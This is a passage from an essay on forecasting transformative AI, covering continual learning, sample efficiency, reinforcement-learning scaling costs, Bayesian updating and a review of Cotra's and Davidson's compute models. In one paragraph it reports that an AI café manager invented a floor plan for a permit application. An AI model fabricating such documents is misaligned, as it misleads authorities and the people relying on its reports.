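|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
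| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are a choice, and the total of 57 is not a probability. If most jobs depend on remembering what happened last month, the zero for memory storage should lower the total by far more than ten points.

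Engineers can already partly work around that zero. They can have the model compress a long session into a summary and continue from it, but Patel found that summaries lose too much. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change. In a reply to Patel's June essay, an AI 2027 co-author described a cruder method, in which a company retrains the model every week, and eventually every day, on its recent work.

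Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied, thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that AI can do the same, though it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. He considers this a difference of degree because AI is improving at both.

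Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. The AI 2027 writer gave even odds that human-like learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because AI that can replace programmers would speed up the search for it. Patel finds this very implausible because people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that a machine without a child's ability to learn will solve it.

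Some defenders of short timelines say that AI has changed the economy so little because companies are slow to adopt new technology. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, answers that skilled immigrants join the economy straight away, and that AGI would be able to do the same. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI already exists, but a weaker reason to doubt that current methods can lead to it.

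The best evidence so far that AI doesn't need to learn on the job came at the end of 2025. Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says tens of thousands of other programmers reacted much the same way to Claude Opus 4.5, though he could see no progress at all on continual learning in that period. More computation and more reinforcement learning had made each step reliable enough for the model to finish long projects.

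So the missing ability mattered less for programming than the sceptics had expected. But a lack of memory hinders a system less in programming than in most tasks, because the code records most of what earlier work achieved. A forecaster who uses the research bar for transformative AI should raise w more on this evidence than one who uses the remote-work bar.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. LeCun makes the same point with his example of a teenager who learns to drive in hours. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from the same month, tries to measure the difference. Even if a professional StarCraft player had spent two-thirds of his first 35 years on the game, AlphaStar would have needed over 2,500 times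 as much practice.

AI companies can partly make up for slow learning with more training, since a model has to learn something only once for every copy to use it. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which he expected soon, equals more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argues that if AI could learn as efficiently as a person with as little computation as a brain, existing computers would already be enough to make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expects AI to become very capable while it still learns slowly.

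Volume doesn't help where examples don't exist, and the essay points out that there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions and few of closed-door negotiations. Patel tells of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn to do this. But the network would have to learn from slides prepared the way one particular laboratory prepares them, and her job contains a hundred such tasks, none of them worth a separate training programme.

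Within a single session, the 2026 models learn much faster than these arguments suggest. With a favourable harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. Forecasters who lowered w because they believed language models need thousands of attempts to learn a new game should now reverse most of that reduction.

### Unfamiliar and messy problems

Karpathy's pessimism in October came partly from his experience writing a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines. He had arranged the code in an unusual way, but the coding models kept treating it as the usual kind and suggesting a standard component that he had deliberately replaced. He concluded that models are weak at code nobody has written before, which AI research requires, and gave this as a reason for his longer timelines.

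*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* goes further and claims that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That claim was contradicted about six months later, in May 2026, when, as Wiblin describes, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics and found the proof by working through possible approaches until one held up. This method suits mathematics because a wrong step eventually becomes apparent.

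Anthropic's own figures are also some evidence that larger models close part of this gap. Claude's success rate on harder, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months, and Wiblin thinks most of the jump came from the switch to Mythos, a much larger model. Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is weaker than its headline result, in which Mythos chose better than the company's staff 64% of the time, because that result covers only cases where the researchers believed they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, AI did better only 20% of the time. AI also judged which choices were better.

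Models do worst on long, loosely specified tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while its creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. AA-Briefcase tests models on a month's office work based on thousands of untidy files. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

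Andon Labs has gone beyond simulations and put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan for a permit application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, but many new cafés lose money, so the losses alone prove little. The shop provides stronger evidence, because its AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglected strategy.

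Wiblin says AI has gone from catastrophic failure at messy work to "mere failure". Nobody has a common scale for tidy and messy tasks, so he can't tell whether the gap between AI's performance on them is growing or shrinking. Forecasters would most like to know this because it affects whether current methods are enough. They may still be enough, only later, if AI is improving at messy tasks half as fast as at tidy ones, but they won't be if its progress on messy tasks levels off.

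### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

The reply that scale will close a capability gap is useful only if companies can afford the scale. Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to train a model. Karpathy explained to Patel that a model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, and the training procedure reinforces every step of the successful attempts, including the wrong turns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting the next word does.

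Ord estimates the compute required from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on a mathematics competition against how long the model thinks and how much reinforcement learning it received. Thinking 100 times longer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times as much. The combined training curve for o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

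He then converts this into generations of GPT. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computation for initial training on text. Other researchers estimate that such a step improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase (three powers of ten) in the computation used for thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as thinking does for the same improvement, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase.

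Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of training, doing ten times as much adds only 10%. But xAI suggested in July 2025 that it was already spending as much computation on reinforcement learning as on the first stage of training for its model Grok 4. At that level, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. For a further millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity.

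Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concludes that scaling reinforcement learning by 10 or 100 times might bring another jump or two, and that most later gains would have to come from longer and more expensive thinking. He says this "lengthens timelines". *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses the same calculation to reach a much stronger conclusion, that scaling to AGI is physically impossible. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and a footnote added later gives less than 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034.

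The calculation can't support those odds. The essay says the millionfold increase would bring a gain that users might not notice, but Ord equates that increase with a whole GPT generation. More importantly, his calculation covers only one way of improving one kind of model with the training algorithms of the time. The essay also concedes that nobody knows when researchers will find the missing ideas, and that they could come soon. Someone who believes that can't set B close to zero. Under Lindy's law, an idea as big as the transformer has an 18% chance of arriving and reaching a working system within seven years, even with a five-year lag. If such an idea is what AGI lacks, the forecast can't be lower than 18%, even with w at zero.

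Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the calculation. Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the computation axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the same gain would take three tenfold increases in computation instead of six, or a thousandfold increase instead of a millionfold one. xAI would still need 1,000 data centres, but the run would use about two days' worth of the world's electricity instead of five years' worth.

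Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs an AI $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of reaching a certain score on FrontierMath fell to about a third in eight months, which is near the slow end of that range. Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning mostly helps by making longer thinking productive, and warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

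Events in 2026 are consistent with both views. Progress continued at the faster pace that began in late 2024, but Ord had allowed for another jump or two. Mythos also suggests that companies could still improve models by the older method of training bigger ones on more text. Wiblin lists as one of the year's main findings that letting models think longer had contributed less to progress than people believed.

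Even if Ord is exactly right, his result doesn't change the probability of the any-price claim, because it is about how much scaling costs, not whether scaling works. It does lower the probability of the race claim, since expensive methods give rivals more time, and it shifts the curve for current methods to later dates.

### Why a persistent gap says more

Suppose that transformative AI must be able to learn on the job, and that w, the probability that current methods are enough, starts at 80%. Forecasters should lower w if models still can't learn on the job after an increase in scale that had a real chance of making them able to. The fact that today's models can't do it shouldn't change w, because it is already expected whether or not current methods are enough.

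A forecaster might assume that each tenfold increase in computation has a 25% chance of closing the gap if current methods are enough, and no chance if an insight is missing. Each failure then multiplies the odds that current methods are enough by 0.75. If that probability, w, starts at 80%, it falls to 75% after one failure, 63% after three, and 42% after six. Failures by six models of similar size from rival companies would be much weaker evidence than six failed increases, because the models share their methods and tend to fail for the same reason.

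Ord estimates that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold by November 2025, or six tenfold increases, and GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage. Taken literally, this would put w at 42%. But companies aimed that training at mathematics and programming and hardly tried to teach memory. If each tenfold increase had only a 5% chance of closing the gap, w falls only to 75%. Doubt about whether the ability is necessary also limits the fall. With the original 25% chance per increase and a 50% chance that transformative AI doesn't need the ability, w falls to 70%, assuming that the gap stays open if the ability isn't needed.

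How the scores change over time also matters. In Hendrycks's table, GPT-4, from 2023, scores zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, so a sceptic could have cited either as a missing capability. By 2025 the reasoning score had risen to seven, while the memory storage score was still zero. Only memory storage is a persistent gap, and nobody could have known that from GPT-4's scores alone.

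### When nothing arrives

The most general gap is the absence of transformative AI itself. If t years pass without it, the new value of w is:

w·(1 − A) / [w·(1 − A) + (1 − w)·(1 − B)]

In the earlier example, w is 80% and the median wait is five years if current methods are enough. If they aren't, there is a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives, and otherwise the median wait is 25 years. After ten years, transformative AI would still be absent in 25% of the cases where current methods are enough and 78% of the cases where they aren't. Multiplying the original odds of 4 to 1 by 0.25/0.78 gives about 1.3 to 1, so w falls to 56%.

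| Years without transformative AI | w | Never arrives | Median further wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69% | 3.5% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 56% | 6% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 29% | 12% | 18 |
| 30 | 11% | 18% | 29 |

The expected wait gets longer as time passes, even if forecasters don't change what counts as transformative AI. Patel admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. He thinks it is rational to conclude that such work requires more than he had realised.

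How much w falls depends on how long the forecaster expected the wait to be. If the median wait with current methods had been 15 years instead of five, ten years of waiting would lower w only to 76%. Forecasters who expect a shorter wait should therefore lower w more after the same delay.

Calendar years are also a crude measure of how thoroughly current methods have been tested. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that training computation is growing more than fourfold a year and, like the trend-based forecasts, predicts that growth will slow around 2030. A year in which computation quadruples is a much stronger test than one in which it grows by a quarter. If governments halted development for five of the ten years, only the other five would count, and w would be 69% instead of 56%.

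A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same failure against current methods twice. If AI still can't learn on the job in ten years and hasn't transformed the world, the missing ability may be the reason it hasn't. Someone who has already lowered w because the ability is missing should lower it only slightly more because transformative AI hasn't arrived, since the missing ability already made that outcome likely.

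## Checking past estimates against events

We can't yet use events to check estimates of w, the probability that current methods are enough for transformative AI. But forecasters also publish the inputs to their models, such as how fast they expect spending on chips to grow. Some of these inputs include predictions for dates that have since passed, which anyone can compare with what happened.

The dates predicted by the oldest forecasts based on computing power have begun to pass. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and got the late 2020s, close to many forecasts today. Alexander thinks Moravec's first date was wrong because Moravec counted the computation needed to run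 a mind and overlooked the far larger amount needed to train one. If so, the error is only weak evidence about whether neural networks are enough.

Cotra's biological anchors model is a better test case, because she published a number for each input and six years have passed.

### One growth rate

Cotra's dates depend on effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Tom Davidson published a successor to her model in 2023. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data put the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year.

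Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. They ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. They badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to rise 30% each year when it actually rose about 200%, or threefold. Correcting that input alone would have raised their expected growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition to estimate the speed of algorithmic progress. Later research found that measured progress is about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. The image recognition task counts as easy, so it is a poor guide to progress in building the most capable models, which is hard. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's review, pointed out that the study Cotra used had also found much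 faster progress on other tasks, with the required computation halving every 25 days to six months. So some evidence for a higher rate was already available in 2020.

An error in a yearly growth rate compounds. Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, and 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 140,000. The next table starts from GPT-3's training run of roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and shows when effective compute would reach the median compute requirement for each of four of Cotra's anchors.

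| Anchor | Median cost (FLOP) | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

Both columns assume that growth never slows. Cotra expected it to slow, so her own dates were later than those in the third column. The growth rate still mattered a lot because it affects how much the date depends on which anchor gets more weight. The dates from the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 13 years apart at the slower rate, but only seven years apart at the faster rate.

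Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates. The cheapest and most expensive anchors cancel each other out.

### What Davidson added

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* keeps the core of Cotra's model but replaces her fixed curves for progress with projections that depend on what goes into research, including money, researchers and work done by AI.

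He also modeled automation as gradual. In his report for Open Philanthropy, his best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. Once AI can do a substantial share of the work, investors see how much money it could make and spend far more on it. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so better AI starts to make that research faster.

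In the original online version of Davidson's model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year before feedback from AI automation began. A 10,000-fold increase would take ten years at that rate, but Davidson expected it to take about three with the feedback, according to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The difference of about seven years would account for most of the move in the median from 2053 to 2043, though Davidson also made many smaller changes.

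Events haven't tested this part of the model much. Alexander thinks AI's contribution to its own development has barely begun to have effects, so it can't explain why AI progressed faster than Cotra expected between 2020 and 2025.

### The other correction

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's numbers. John Crox, who did the recalculation in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), describes two changes, only one of which is to the growth rate. His figures also differ from Alexander's. He puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year and the model's original date at about 2040.

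| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is an average over three scenarios, in which full automation comes in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035.

Crox estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10³² FLOP in effective compute, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶. He started from an estimate that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's assumptions, going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes somewhat less. Crox applied this smaller increase to the largest models of 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

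Crox drew on interviews with AI researchers and on RE-Bench, where the best models matched people who had worked for about four hours, to estimate the 2.5% share, but he concedes that it is hard to ground in data. He considers the change to this share more debatable than the faster growth. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the estimate of algorithmic progress comes from few data points and can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

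Crox's table qualifies the lesson that the weights on the anchors mattered less than one growth rate. Dropping the extreme anchors leaves the centre of the distribution where it was, so it doesn't test what happens if the centre is wrong. Crox lowered the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by at least as many years as the faster growth does, whichever change he makes first. An error that made every anchor too high would therefore have mattered a great deal, even though Cotra could have chosen the relative weights badly without much harm.

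### Did current methods keep working?

Cotra gave a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough. Otherwise, she assumed that familiar methods would keep improving with more computation. That assumption has held so far. Alexander says she was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress.

His critics dispute how much of the recent progress came from the methods of 2020. One estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations were about 100 times apart. This critic argued that much of the progress came instead from letting models think for longer, and that this was the kind of new technique Yudkowsky had in mind when he said people wouldn't wait for deep learning to pay off in the 2050s. Yudkowsky agreed, saying he had meant that even a modest change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation, and blamed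 his own writing for the misunderstanding. Another participant defended Cotra, arguing that longer thinking gave about two years of progress at almost no cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't keep changing the trend.

If Yudkowsky is right, part of the threefold yearly gain in algorithms comes from ideas that nobody was using in 2020, which fits the view that the trend reflects steady innovation.

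The corrected models can't be used to test whether current methods are enough, because they predict AGI whenever effective compute is high enough. Crox's 2030 date therefore assumes that current methods are enough.

### Whether the corrections vindicate the model

Alexander judges a model from 2020 generously. Correcting one or two of its inputs gives dates that would have looked prescient, and he takes this as a reason to trust careful forecasting more. He also thinks people were wrong to treat the model's uncertainty as a reason to relax, since its dates turned out to be too late.

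The opposing case starts from Cotra's published probabilities, which gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by today's typical median date. Marius Hobbhahn had already complained that her model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. If Cotra had given even odds to the two growth rates in the first table, half of the medium-horizon anchor's probability would have centred on about 2031.

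Strictly, the predicted dates haven't been proved wrong yet. Critics and defenders both judge them by newer forecasts, which could be wrong too. Suppose one person gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and another accepted the model's 8%. If it arrives by then, the result favours the first estimate by about six to one, and if it doesn't, the result favours the second by a little under two to one.

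A model with several adjustable inputs can also produce almost any date, so getting the right one afterwards is weak evidence for the model. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he put in his own values and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why users of the method don't admit that they start from intuition, if it can give 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he had started with dates around 2050, and that working with the model was one of the main things that changed his mind. He accepts that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and says the model helped him refine his.

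Another commenter suspected that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure would have led her to adjust something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander doubted this, because only one study had measured what she needed, which left her little room to choose. The commenter answered that in 2022 she moved her date ten years earlier for about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. That reply shows that she had more room to choose than Alexander thought, but it isn't evidence that social pressure influenced her choices.

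A more technical objection is that one of the anchors may have no real connection to the quantity it stands for. Multiplying five rough guesses can work well if each is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, because the typical error in the product is then less than fivefold. It fails if one guess is unrelated to what it is meant to estimate, and one critic thinks the computation done by ancient nematodes is such a guess. He compares the model to an economic forecast whose low end assumes the Second Coming and whose high end assumes help from aliens. The errors at the two extremes may cancel out, but readers would still have good reason to distrust the forecaster.

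Alexander's *Open Thread 422* highlights a similar weakness that Schneider-Joseph found in the brain-sized anchors. Cotra had estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are a poor measure of the algorithms of 2020. Yet the model counts algorithmic progress from that year. If efficiency triples every year, a factor of 300 equals about five years of progress. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which might avoid some of the problem.

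Yudkowsky mostly criticises Open Philanthropy, for sponsoring and promoting an estimate he considered obviously wrong. A defender answers that in 2020 many people around the organisation expected transformative AI even later than the report did, so it moved them in the right direction. They can both be right, because a model can improve its readers' views and still give them too narrow a range. The corrections made since 2020 show only that the same model could have used better numbers.

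Crox published predictions in advance, which are a fairer test. In his central scenario, AI could automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. In his aggressive scenario, AI beats researchers on nearly all older benchmarks, including the three lower tiers of FrontierMath, by about the end of 2025, and does every AI research task by the end of 2026. In his conservative scenario, AI doesn't significantly speed up AI research until the early 2030s.

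The aggressive scenario already looks wrong, since Epoch AI found that 2025 models could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even with many attempts. The conservative scenario looks too slow, because Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster. The central scenario is still plausible. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's research, which is close to what Crox expected for 2026, although Anthropic is assessing itself and the two measures count different things. Because the scenarios are spread over nine years, it also isn't surprising that one of them is still plausible after two years.

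### A checklist for published probabilities

Five questions help to interpret any published probability that current methods are enough. Cotra's 90% serves as an example.

1. **Which claim is it about?** Hers is the any-price claim, with evolution's total computation as roughly the highest price. It doesn't mean that language models have a 90% chance of getting there first.
2. **What counts as transformative AI?** In 2020 she meant AI that could do nearly all remote work. The probability for automating AI research alone should be at least as high.
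3. **Which date's methods does it cover?** It covers those of 2020, plus whatever researchers could design in two to five years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model about four years later, so a success for reasoning training can count in favour of the 90%, though a stricter definition of the methods of 2020 would exclude it.
4. **What happens in the other branch?** She assumed that if no anchor was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Someone who expects researchers to find a missing insight within 20 years could accept her 90% and still publish a different curve.
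5. **What would change it?** Suppose effective compute passes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the medium-horizon anchor's median, and there is still no transformative AI. That would roughly rule out the three cheaper anchors and half of the medium-horizon one, which together hold half of her weight. The chance that no anchor is enough would double to 20%, and her 90% would fall to 80%.
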